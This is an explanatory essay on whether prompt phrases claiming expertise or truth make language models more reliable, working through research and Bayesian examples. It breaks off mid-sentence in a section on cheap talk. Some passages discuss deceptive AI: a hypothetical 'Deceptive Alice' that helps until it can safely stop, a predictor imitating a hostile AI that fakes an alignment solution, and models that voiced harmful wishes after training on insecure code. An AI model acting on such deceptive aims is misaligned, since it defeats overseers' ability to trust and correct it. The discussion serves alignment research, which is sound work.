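# Do prompts that claim expertise, accuracy or truthfulness make a language model more reliable?

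## How a text predictor responds to a claim in its prompt

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is in a given text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Developers train a neural network on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, adjusting the network until its probabilities fit the words that actually come next. To produce text, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The text the user supplies at the start is the prompt.

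When people write in a prompt that the answer comes from a leading expert, or that the account is true, a text predictor continues the prompt as documents containing such claims usually continue. Many people add these claims in the hope of a more accurate answer. The hope seems reasonable, since experts are right more often than other people about their own subject, but a text predictor has no expert to consult.

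### The prompt as evidence about a document

The writers in a corpus contradict one another, but each document is mostly consistent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a good predictor must therefore infer, from the opening of a text, what sort of author is likely to have produced it. He demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia that has three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 unlabelled articles, each made up of ten propositions from a single author. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and the rest fitted only type O. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified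 the type of author in 98% of new articles.

The network learned which propositions appear together, regardless of whether they were true, so an article that opens in the style of type B tends to continue in that style. In another of Andreas's examples, a text begins to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, and a plausible continuation has to draw on the other beliefs of someone who thinks so.

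Something similar happens with real text, which is messier than an encyclopedia of propositions. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was pleased. But models sometimes contradict what the writer has said. In an example from Andreas, a GPT-3 model is given a sentence in which the writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and it continues with the memory that she always made it for them as a child.

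*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the idea a formal shape. Each document arises in two steps: first a hidden variable takes a value, which stands for the task or intent behind the document, and then that value fixes the probabilities of the words. If *k* stands for the kind of document, an ideal predictor's forecast is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{next word} \mid k, \text{prompt})$$

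Conditioning means giving a predictor some text and taking what it predicts will follow. The opening of a prompt affects the prediction largely through the weights, P(*k* | prompt), by making some kinds of document more probable and others less. Saying that a phrase "selects" a kind of document is shorthand for this shift. The model does not look up a stored page, and the prompt may be new. The formula describes how an ideal predictor would behave and does not specify what a real network computes.

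### One question with three openings

One example is the question "Can tinnitus be cured?" Tinnitus is a ringing or buzzing in the ears with no outside source. Most long-lasting cases have no established cure, although hearing aids and therapy can make the sound easier to live with. The continuations below are invented to show the reasoning and are not model output.

If nothing comes before the question, it might be from a health service's website, a patients' forum, a magazine column or a list of things people type into search engines. The model's prediction blends the text likely to follow in each of these. In the terms of *Beyond the Prompt*, the ambiguity is high because the prompt leaves the hidden variable, here the source of the text, uncertain.

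Adding "Written by a leading expert" to the start of the prompt makes documents that carry such a line more probable relative to the forum thread. These include some patient leaflets and review articles, but also pages that sell ear drops, which give the opposite answer.

"This is a true account" instead makes first-person stories more likely, such as a memoir of living with the condition, a testimonial for a remedy, or perhaps a ghost story that opens with a claim to be true. In many of these the ringing stops, because that makes a better story. Whether the phrase makes reliable documents more or less likely overall depends on how often it appears in them compared with unreliable ones.

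Princeton lecture slides reproduce an example from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin and colleagues, in which the opening of a prompt changed the answer, though the openings made no claim to expertise or truth. GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was given a question about great investments with no risk at all. Its answer was to buy gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after an opening in the style of a conspiracy theorist, and to buy a house after one in the style of a blog post. Both answers were wrong, since none of these investments is free of risk.

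### Conditioning on the claim, not on its truth

A prompt that makes a claim conditions a language model on the fact that the text makes the claim, not on the claim being true. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* by comparing the corpus to the output of a camera. The camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things and developers collect, filter and store some of that writing. The model predicts what the camera will show, so its user can condition it only on things the camera could record. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional.

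Earlier work gives the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the picture does not change. A model that predicts pictures, given that the camera shows a diamond, has to allow for both a real diamond and a screen. Similarly, the phrase "written by a leading expert" could appear on text by an expert, a copywriter, a novelist or a crank. It is still evidence that an expert wrote the text, to the extent that people rarely use it falsely.

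Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, a prompt containing only a heading that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model's output began with a statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, which is roughly what an article with that title would have contained in 2023. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the output included a claim to present a full solution. They point out that this could reflect a better attempt at the problem or merely a higher chance of claiming success. They took only one sample for each heading, from a model that had received further training after learning to predict text, so the results illustrate the difficulty but don't measure the effect of the heading.

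A user might add a second assurance that the first is true. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay, considers a prompt that opens by promising that the story is entirely true and factual, then describes a character named Jane who has an IQ of 9,000 and is perfectly honest. The essay objects that the promise is one more sentence in the same text. A reader of a printed book can hold the preface to a different standard from the novel behind it, but a prompt has no preface in that sense. An absurd IQ is evidence of fiction, and a work of fiction can also open with a promise that it is true. The essay reports no measurements. It allows that a modest description can help, if characters described that way give correct answers more often in the corpus.

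### Four kinds of phrase

People who discuss such prompts often run together phrases that do different work.

| Kind of phrase | Example | What the words concern |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the author | "Written by a leading expert" | who produced the text |
| Claim about the content | "This is a true account" | whether the text as a whole is accurate |
| Certainty marker | "I'm certain it's" | how firmly a writer commits to one statement |
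| Instruction | "Answer truthfully" | what somebody should do next |

A reliability claim is a statement inside a text that its author is an expert or that its content is accurate or true. The claim about the author can be true when the claim about the content is false, and vice versa. For example, a neurologist may write a thriller, and a patient with no medical training may give an accurate account of her own illness.

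A certainty marker is narrower. It applies to a single statement, usually in the middle of a text, and expresses the writer's confidence, which a person can have without any expertise. It also appears in other settings, such as quizzes, quarrels and spoken dialogue. An instruction makes no claim, so it cannot be true or false. In a corpus, the words "answer truthfully" appear in questionnaires and in courtroom scenes, where the answer may well be a lie.

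Some common prompts are phrased as claims but used as instructions. People write "You are an expert in biology", for example, to tell the model to behave like a biologist. Researchers have tested expert-persona prompts like this one far more often than the line "written by a leading expert". An experiment on one kind of phrase is weak evidence about another, even when both contain the word "expert".

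### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The effect of such a claim also depends on how developers trained the model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the term base model for a model that has completed only the first phase of training, predicting a corpus of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow requests. The chat assistants that most people use are instruction-tuned.

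OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, compares GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned version. Both were asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a sensible prediction, since a page that contains one such request may well be a list of them. InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Hired labellers wrote examples of good responses to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those. People then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it further.

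In a base model, "answer truthfully" is a line from some document, and it makes documents that contain such lines more probable. In an instruction-tuned model, the same line resembles the many requests that developers rewarded the model for fulfilling. At the top of a message to a chat assistant, "written by a leading expert" may also work like the request "write this as a leading expert would". If accuracy then rises, the cause could be the documents that the phrase makes more probable or the training to comply with requests, and the rise alone doesn't show which.

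The boundary is less sharp than the two definitions suggest. A base model will behave like an assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of a conversation with one, because the most probable continuation of a request in such a document is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention an earlier set-up that did this by putting fourteen sample conversations at the start of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites further findings that a suitable prompt or a few good examples can draw much of the behaviour of a fully trained assistant out of a base model.

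In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues go further and propose that an instruction-tuned model is still mainly a predictor. In their account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, and the model keeps predicting what that character would say. Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, as though the training had changed the character. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the opposite result would have fitted equally well, because most insecure code is written by careless programmers who mean no harm. That objection seems fair, since the explanation came after the result. The commenter conceded that the opposite result would be harder to explain in another case, where models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if they were living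 in the nineteenth century.

Marks and colleagues do not claim to know how complete their account is. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training may make models less like predictors of characters, and notes that such training grew substantially during 2025. A chat model's response to a reliability claim is therefore indirect evidence about document selection, and results from early chat models may not carry over to recent ones. Testing document selection directly requires a base model and a prompt laid out like a document.

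### Reliable documents and correct answers

A document is reliable if its factual statements are mostly correct, regardless of what it claims about itself or of its author's credentials and sincerity. A hobbyist's accurate page is therefore more reliable than an eminent surgeon's memoir that is full of errors. A novel is usually unreliable in this sense, although nobody has been dishonest, because a model that continues it will state things that are false outside the story. Reliability is a matter of degree, so the definition sets no exact threshold for "mostly".

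Users usually want one correct answer, and the chance of getting it differs from the chance of a reliable document, because reliable documents contain mistakes and unreliable ones get many things right. The page that sells ear drops may describe the anatomy of the ear accurately. Suppose, with invented figures, that reliable documents answer the tinnitus question correctly 95% of the time and unreliable ones 40% of the time. If an opening raises the probability of a reliable document from 50% to 80%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 67.5% to 84%. For the capital of France, the two figures might be 99% and 97%. The same shift would then raise the chance of a correct answer only from 98% to 98.6%, which an experiment of ordinary size would miss. A test made of easy questions can therefore show no effect even when a phrase substantially changes the kind of document the model predicts.

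Errors also come from the model's own limits. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point of water. Similarly, a language model may make an error because it is continuing a document in which the mistake belongs, or because it is continuing a textbook and fails to produce what the textbook would have contained. Better conditioning can remove the first kind of error but not the second, because describing an expert doesn't supply a fact that the network never learned.

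## Proposals to obtain expert work by describing an expert author

Describing an expert in a prompt may bring out knowledge that an ordinary prompt leaves unused, though it can't add knowledge the model lacks. Several writers have therefore proposed starting the prompt with a description of a good author and letting the model predict what that author would write. Some wanted better translations, and others hoped that a model that only predicts text could produce research on keeping powerful AI systems safe.

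### The masterful translator

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) give an early account of the method in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They describe a language model as a superposition of authors and conclude that a prompt should fit poorly with continuations the user does not want. "Translate French to English" followed by a French sentence is a poor prompt by this standard, because another French sentence could easily come next.

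One of their own prompts gives a French phrase and then states that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They tested it on two sizes of GPT-3, a base model, with sentences from a standard translation test. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's short word sequences overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the three prompts below included an example translation.

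| Prompt | Smaller model (Babbage) | Larger model (Curie) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original wording | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The translator prompt beat OpenAI's wording by a wide margin, but so did a prompt with two plain labels and no claim of skill. The translator prompt scored 3 points higher than the labels on the smaller model and 0.4 points lower on the larger one. The two prompts also differ in layout, so even the 3-point gain may have nothing to do with the word "masterful". Reynolds and McDonell tested only French into English, for lack of time and money, and they report no margins of error in their table.

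BLOOM, a base model trained on 46 languages, allows a similar comparison. One of the prompts in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) introduces the answer with "a good L2 translation is" (L2 is the target language). Another only asks what the version in the target language should say. BLOOM's developers, in *BLOOM* (2022), describe a form of the second prompt as consistently better. With one solved example, however, the "good" prompt scored slightly higher from French into English, at 36.6 against 35.4. These prompts also differ by more than one word. The developers' main problems were that the model kept writing after the translation ended or answered in the wrong language. Solved examples greatly reduced both problems, but praising the translator would not obviously fix either.

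Reynolds and McDonell also suggest naming a well-known person. A user with a moral question could ask how Gandhi or Ayn Rand would answer it, since either name implies a set of opinions that would take paragraphs to describe. This suits questions of opinion better than questions of fact, because the name makes that person's views more probable whether they are right or wrong. Another suggestion is to stage a conversation between a teacher and a student. They warn that directly instructing the model to be thorough and to point out the user's mistakes might produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. They advise setting up a situation in which people usually behave well, without stating the good qualities.

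### Why predict people and not AIs

Hubinger and colleagues apply the method to a much harder task, research on AI alignment. They propose to train a model purely as a predictor and condition it on situations in which human researchers have done good work. They think a network trained this way is relatively unlikely to acquire hidden aims, because prediction is a simple objective.

The remaining danger depends on whose writing the model predicts. If it predicts the work of a hostile AI, it may write what that AI would write, even if the model is no smarter than a person. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Nobody should take his advice, even though he is only human. They think articles written by people, including unusual people, are fairly safe to predict.

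Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how easily a model's prediction can drift from human authors to AI ones. Given only the heading "The future of AI", a GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland article and ended it by stating that an AI had written it. When they added the words "This article was written by" directly under the heading, the model supplied the name Sophia. They note that this model was trained to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

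Asking for better work makes the problem worse because it raises the probability that the predicted author is an AI rather than a human expert. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from two human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to human researchers solving the alignment problem within a year, and one in ten thousand to a hostile AI already existing that would fake such a solution. If a prompt then shows a full solution dated next year, the predictor would treat the hostile AI as a hundred times more likely than the researchers to have written it.

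Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to lower the probability of a hidden AI, such as conditioning on a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, so that nobody could have built a powerful AI. None of them brings that probability below the predictor's starting estimate. They also consider asking for less, on the grounds that describing an author is safe only for work that people could plausibly have produced. A prompt could then describe a very good researcher, but not one far beyond any who has lived.

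### Three authors who fit the same description

Adam Jermyn, one of the co-authors of that paper, had worked through a concrete prompt the year before, in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). The prompt begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" and adds that she would like to help humans align AI. An interview follows, in which the model supplies Alice's answers. Jermyn supposes that Alice then does well on a set of test problems in alignment research, and lists three kinds of author who fit everything so far:

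- Aligned Alice is a capable researcher who really wants to help.
- Deceptive Alice is an AI with a goal of its own, which gives helpful answers until it can safely stop.
- Confused Alice is a human being who sincerely believes that she is the best in the world, but is overconfident and happened to do well on the test.

Confused Alice matters most for ordinary questions of fact because she is honest but mistaken about her own ability. A prompt that stressed Alice's honesty would therefore fit her just as well.

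Jermyn addresses Confused Alice by adding 132 mathematical theorems to the prompt, each with Alice's proof, as evidence of her skill. Someone who is merely overconfident is unlikely to produce so many correct proofs, so they make an author with real mathematical ability more probable. Jermyn acknowledges that they make a good alignment researcher more probable only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated.

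Jermyn also notes that a user can include only proofs that people already have, so this prompt can't describe an Alice much more capable than the best humans. To get past this limit, he replaces the proofs with a report that Alice claims to have solved 47 open problems and that three computer programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. He acknowledges that an Alice who had taken over the world could have arranged the confirmations, so he suggests opening the interview by asking her for some of the proofs and then checking them.

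That last step probably does more than the description. A user who can check the proofs doesn't need to trust the author, and if the model can't produce any, the user learns that the prompt has failed. But the step works only when answers are easy to check, which isn't true of many questions people ask experts.

Proofs don't rule out Deceptive Alice, who may be an excellent mathematician. Jermyn proposes to trap her with a prompt describing a world in which any AI that passes a very hard test receives control of a country's weapons and factories, at great cost to humans. An AI that wants to help would refuse, while a deceptive one would have reason to reveal itself by passing. Jermyn admits that the trap would miss an Alice who planned only to steer humanity gently over a very long time.

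Jermyn's prompts have a separate section headed "Observations", whose contents he treats as true in the world the model is predicting. But a real language model receives the whole prompt as one text, and a novelist could write the report of seven researchers as easily as the sentence about being the world's best. The 132 printed proofs are stronger evidence, because few people write out long correct proofs for a character in a story, but they help only if the network's predictions differ between correct proofs and convincing nonsense. Jermyn's proposals assume that the model stays a good model of the world whatever the prompt contains. He says this assumption gives him pause, and that most of the attractive uses become much less plausible without it.

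### An article that claims a solution

Jermyn states facts about the world, whereas Hubinger and colleagues allow only the observation conditionals of the previous section. A predictor has to work backwards from the text to the situations that could have produced it, and then forwards to what would come next. The backward step depends on what the predictor already knows. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but a model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that he left because of an earthquake. Similarly, what a model infers from "leading expert" depends on what it has learned about the people who write those words.

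Their experiment from the previous section, in which they added "ARC Technical Report" to a heading that promised a full solution, shows the difficulty in practice. They took each sample on the first attempt at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always chooses the most probable next word.

The article under the ARC heading is less of an attempt at a solution than it first appears. Hubinger and colleagues print only an introduction, which describes the alignment problem as pressing, states that the report presents a full solution, and lists what the later parts will cover, including a set of principles that it doesn't name. They call the output only "at least seemingly better". It would take many samples under each heading, and judges who assess the ideas without seeing the headings, to tell a better attempt from a bolder claim.

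Because OpenAI had trained this model further with human feedback, the heading may also have worked as a request for a technical report. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that such models are still predictors, but they acknowledge that the extra training makes the result harder to interpret. They tried some of the prompts on davinci, the base model. At temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised passages, although its output still suggested that an article with the plain heading would not contain a solution. They report no result for the ARC heading on the base model. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the ARC label, but they removed that example after further tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real.

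### Fiction and texts from the future

A heading that promises a great deal could also introduce a joke. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious prompt or the title of an April Fools' Day post. They propose adding evidence that a joke would not produce, such as the textbook appearing online on several days other than April 1, technical analysis from other sources, and reports in reliable newspapers. The prompt could also include statements by alignment researchers with cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Attaching web addresses and dates to the training documents would also help. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem of fiction to be mild in the long run.

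This optimism is justified only if the predictor is very good. A signature helps only if the predictor can verify it. Otherwise, random characters that a novelist calls a signature would work as well. Unlikely details can also make things worse. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if the observations are improbable enough, the best explanation may be that somebody is writing a prompt. Because the corpus contains prompts, the predictor may then continue by writing more of the prompt.

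Dates in the future raise a similar problem. A prompt might date a page 2050 to obtain better alignment research, on the assumption that the field will have improved by then. Hubinger and colleagues observed in early 2023 that models tended instead to produce what someone in the present would write while pretending to be in the future. GPT-3.5 often used "today" to mean the real present, even when the prompt gave a later date. Hubinger and colleagues also asked text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often judged the same article inauthentic when it was dated after 2022 and authentic when it was dated earlier.

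The pattern was irregular, and the same article could fail when dated 2050 but pass when dated 2100. The model also accepted reports of midterm elections in a year that had none and of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively conclude that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They suggest that developers could train a model on documents in order of date, so that it always has to predict later text from earlier text.

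Jermyn's most ambitious prompt describes a future in which humanity bans research into more capable AI in 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment, and continues both for 2,000 years. In 4000, researchers claim a solution and write a textbook with proofs, which others spend a century checking. The prompt ends where the contents of the textbook should begin. Jermyn would generate several versions of the textbook from prompts with slightly different histories and compare them.

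A commenter on Jermyn's post worried that such an unlikely history would more probably be the work of a deceptive AI that had taken over and staged it. Hubinger and colleagues later found the same difficulty with asking for too much. Someone asked in reply why such an AI should be more probable than people behaving oddly, since the model learns its probabilities from what people have written. Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate anything at all. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a language model might likewise produce a plausible textbook without doing any of the research that would make it correct.

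### Praise that reads as fiction

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that a perfect predictor of internet text would repeat common misconceptions, however large the model. Asked which colour angers a bull, for example, it would say "red", because that answer often follows the question online. Users therefore describe a character first, then give their question, which is followed by the character's reply. Nardo's example is a smart and honest assistant who sits in a library in Oxford with instant access to an encyclopaedia, and never repeats misconceptions or jokes.

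Nardo thinks that this normally helps, as long as characters praised this way on the internet are right more often. The description of Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000, does not meet this condition. Much of the writing about geniuses comes from films and popular novels, in which a brilliant character speaks a dozen languages and invents gadgets, then makes a stupid mistake for the sake of the plot. The library assistant could be a sensible person or a genius of this kind. The genius becomes more likely as the praise becomes more extreme, so Nardo expects Jane to be more likely to invent a gadget but also to make more mistakes, including in its blueprint.

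Nardo had not tested this prediction, so one commenter asked for a comparison of prompts with no praise, believable praise and absurd praise, using questions that people commonly get wrong. That would be a fair test. Nardo's example, the capital of France, would show very little because the answer is correct even in bad films.

Another commenter argued that a model learns to predict authors, and predicts characters only as authors' inventions. This strengthens Nardo's point about Jane, because the absurd praise is evidence about whoever wrote it. It also means the argument applies less directly to a line such as "written by a leading expert", which makes a claim about the author. Advertisers may overuse that line, but a reader has little reason to think it begins a novel.

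Several replies concerned Nardo's claim that no sentence in a prompt can guarantee that the text is true, because the sentence is itself part of the text. One proposed a special symbol that never occurs on the internet. Developers would put it before training documents they know to be true, and users would put it before their questions. The same commenter doubted that the symbol would keep its meaning for questions much harder than those in the training documents. Another commenter reported that when they asked ChatGPT for a true story, it gave a true one in every case they checked. ChatGPT is instruction-tuned, so this is weak evidence about base models.

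Nardo also doubts that a good character would last through a long text. A dishonest character can pass for an honest one for many pages, but a single lie reveals it, and Nardo argued that a long enough conversation would therefore always end with the dishonest one. Commenters showed that this doesn't follow for an ideal predictor. Suppose that the character is equally likely to be an expert who always answers correctly or a pretender who does so half the time. After *n* correct answers, the probability of the pretender is

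$$P(\text{pretender} \mid n \text{ correct answers}) = \frac{(1/2)^n}{1 + (1/2)^n} = \frac{1}{2^n + 1}$$

After ten correct answers, the probability of a pretender is 1 in 1,025, and the chance that a mistake ever appears is 50%, the same as the chance of a pretender at the start. Nardo accepted the correction. The original argument can hold only for a model that reads a limited stretch of text at a time. If the model can read only the last ten answers, the probability of a pretender never falls below 1 in 1,025, and a pretender will eventually appear. This minimum is lower for a model that can read more text at once.

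### Where an ordinary network falls short

Even a prompt that describes the ideal author may not produce expert work. A commenter replying to Nardo observed that GPT-3 can't play chess like Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, however the prompt describes or flatters the player. The commenter's explanation was that training doesn't reproduce every source of text equally well, and that real models give too little weight to the sources that require the most thought. A prompt can make a transcript of Carlsen's games by far the most probable kind of document, but the network still has to find his next move. Although GPT-3 dates from 2020 and newer models can do much that it could not, identifying an author is different from matching the author's ability for any model.

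Most of what Jermyn and Hubinger's group hope for needs both. The predictor must recognise a correct proof, infer the right cause from an unlikely observation, and work out research that nobody has yet done. The translation prompts need much less. The network has already learned French and English and only has to recognise that a translation should come next, so plain labels were enough. Ordinary factual questions fall between the two. The network may already have learned the right answer alongside several wrong ones, and describing an expert could make the right one more likely.

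## When a claim of reliability raises or lowers the odds of reliability

The line "Written by a leading expert" makes the right answer more likely only if it makes reliable documents more likely, which depends on who writes such lines and how often. We could calculate the effect exactly if we could count the documents in a corpus. The counts below are invented to show how the calculation works.

### The odds formula

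The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3, and 50% to odds of 1. Let *R* mean that a document is reliable, *U* that it is unreliable, and *C* that it makes a particular claim about itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives P(*R* | *C*) = P(*R*) × P(*C* | *R*) / P(*C*), and the same with *U* in place of *R*. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(*C*) and leaves

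$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(U \mid C)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid U)}$$

The left side is the odds that a document is reliable, given that it makes the claim. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or the odds before seeing the claim. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often reliable documents make the claim divided by how often unreliable ones do. The claim raises the odds if this ratio is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is 1.

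A phrase multiplies the odds that a document is reliable by the ratio of its frequency in reliable documents to its frequency in unreliable ones, however common the phrase is. A phrase found in 20% of reliable documents and 10% of unreliable ones has a ratio of 2, and so does a phrase found in two per million reliable documents and one per million unreliable ones. The same ratio changes the probability less when the document was already likely to be reliable. A ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 90% only to 95%.

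A claim of reliability can be a reason for doubt even if most documents that make it are reliable. Suppose that 60% of the documents that make the claim are reliable, compared with 70% of all documents in the corpus. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64, so it lowers the odds that a document is reliable.

A perfect predictor of a corpus would follow the same formula, with the frequencies in the corpus as its probabilities.

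### A thousand invented documents

A hypothetical corpus has 1,000 documents in three genres. Of the 300 academic documents, 90% are reliable and 2% include a claim that a leading expert wrote them. Of the 500 forum posts, 60% are reliable and 1% include the claim. Of the 200 promotional pages, 30% are reliable and 40% include the claim. Overall, 63% of the documents are reliable.

The effect of the claim also depends on how often reliable and unreliable documents of the same genre make it. The table shows two cases. In one, both kinds of document make the claim equally often. In the other, reliable documents make it twice as often as unreliable ones. The total number of claims in each genre is the same in both cases.

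| Genre | Documents | Reliable | Make the claim | Reliable among these, if the claim is unrelated to reliability within the genre | Reliable among these, if reliable documents claim twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 300 | 270 (90%) | 6 | 5.4 (90%) | 5.7 (95%) |
| Forum | 500 | 300 (60%) | 5 | 3.0 (60%) | 3.8 (75%) |
| Promotional | 200 | 60 (30%) | 80 | 24.0 (30%) | 36.9 (46%) |
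| All | 1,000 | 630 (63%) | 91 | 32.4 (36%) | 46.4 (51%) |

If reliable and unreliable documents in the same genre make the claim equally often, only 32.4 of the 91 documents that make it are reliable, or about 36%. Reliable documents make the claim 5.1% of the time (32.4 out of 630) and unreliable ones 15.8% of the time (58.6 out of 370), so the likelihood ratio is about 0.32. The prior odds of reliability are 630 to 370, or 1.70. Multiplying them by the ratio gives odds of 0.55, which is again a probability of 36%. The claim lowers the odds only because most of the documents that make it are advertisements.

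### A claim that helps in every genre and hurts overall

The last column is more surprising, because the claim is evidence of reliability within each genre but evidence against it overall. With a likelihood ratio of 2 in every genre, the claim raises the probability that a document is reliable from 90% to 95% for academic documents, from 60% to 75% for forum posts, and from 30% to 46% for promotional pages. But only 51% of all documents that make the claim are reliable, compared with 63% of the whole corpus, so the overall likelihood ratio is 0.61.

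Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because the two overall figures are averages that weight the genres differently. Promotional pages are 20% of the whole corpus but 88% of the documents that make the claim. Within each genre, documents that make the claim are more likely to be reliable, but documents that make the claim are also much more likely to come from the least reliable genre. In this corpus the second effect is larger. Reliable documents in each genre would have to make the claim about 3.4 times as often as unreliable ones for the two effects to cancel out.

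If the prompt already makes the genre clear, only the favourable effect remains. For an academic document, the prior odds are 9, the ratio of 2 doubles them to 18, and the reliability rises from 90% to 95%. This suggests that a user could put the claim into a prompt that looks like a journal article, so that the predictor gives little probability to other genres.

But the prompt would have to leave very little doubt about the kind of document. Suppose its layout makes an academic document 99% likely and a promotional page 1% likely. The chance of a reliable document is then 89.4%. Promotional pages contain the claim twenty times as often as academic documents, so adding it raises the chance of a promotional page from 1% to about 17%, and the chance of a reliable document falls to 86.6%. With these figures, the claim helps only if the chance of a promotional page is below about 0.6% before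 the claim is added. The calculation also assumes that promotional pages in the form of journal articles contain the claim no more often than other promotional pages, but they probably contain it more often.

Developers can change the result by filtering the corpus. If they removed nine out of ten promotional pages from this corpus, 70% of the remaining documents would be reliable, as would 69% of those that made the claim, so the claim would make almost no difference. If they removed all the promotional pages, 71% of the remaining documents would be reliable, compared with 86% of those that made the claim. The same phrase could therefore help with one base model and hurt with another, depending on what their developers left out.

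Leaving the claim out is also evidence, but very weak. In the last column, 64% of the documents that don't make the claim are reliable, compared with 63% of all documents. The claim is rare outside advertising, so a reader would expect almost any document to leave it out.

### What gets into the corpus

In the example above, genre is a common cause because it affects both how accurate a document is and whether it contains boasts. A link between boasting and error can also come from a common effect, which statisticians call a collider.

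Suppose that half of all the texts people write are accurate, half are heavily promoted, and the two properties are independent. The corpus includes a text if it is accurate or promoted, because people pass on good texts and authors spread the ones they promote. Out of every four texts, the corpus therefore includes one that is both accurate and promoted, one that is only accurate, and one that is only promoted, and it leaves out one that is neither.

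Every unpromoted text in the corpus is accurate, because unpromoted texts were recorded only if they were accurate. Only half of the promoted texts are accurate. Half of the accurate texts in the corpus and all of the inaccurate ones are promoted, so promotion has a likelihood ratio of one half as evidence of accuracy. It lowers the odds that a recorded text is accurate from 2:1 to 1:1. Among all the texts that people wrote, the likelihood ratio was exactly 1, so promotion did not change the odds.

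A less strict rule weakens the effect without removing it. If the corpus also records half of the texts that are neither accurate nor promoted, two thirds of its unpromoted texts are accurate, compared with half of its promoted ones. The distortion appears when promotion can make up for a lack of accuracy, so not every kind of selection creates a link. Suppose that accuracy doubles a text's chance of getting in and promotion doubles it again, so that the chances are 10% for a text with neither, 20% with one, and 40% with both. Then two thirds of the texts in the corpus are accurate, whether or not they were promoted.

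Web pages can spread because they are useful or because somebody worked to make them visible, so some distortion of this kind seems likely in web text, though the example doesn't show how large it is. A user can reduce the effect of genre by making the genre clear in the prompt, but can't correct for the collider in a similar way, because a model trained on the corpus has only recorded texts to learn from. Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of a corpus to a camera's output applies here too, since the camera's position affects which things seem to go together.

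### Claims that cost nothing

These calculations show what happens if unreliable writers often make the claim, but they don't explain why those writers would make it. Economists have studied this question as "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send, don't bind the sender and can't be verified.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally but doesn't know whether her ability is high or low, and considers the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job for an able person and an undemanding one for a less able person. In their first example, Sally wants the job that suits her, because she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability were high and too stressed in the demanding one if it were low. She tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her. Sally could say "My ability is high" just as easily if it were low, but she would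 have no reason to, so Rayco can rely on the claim.

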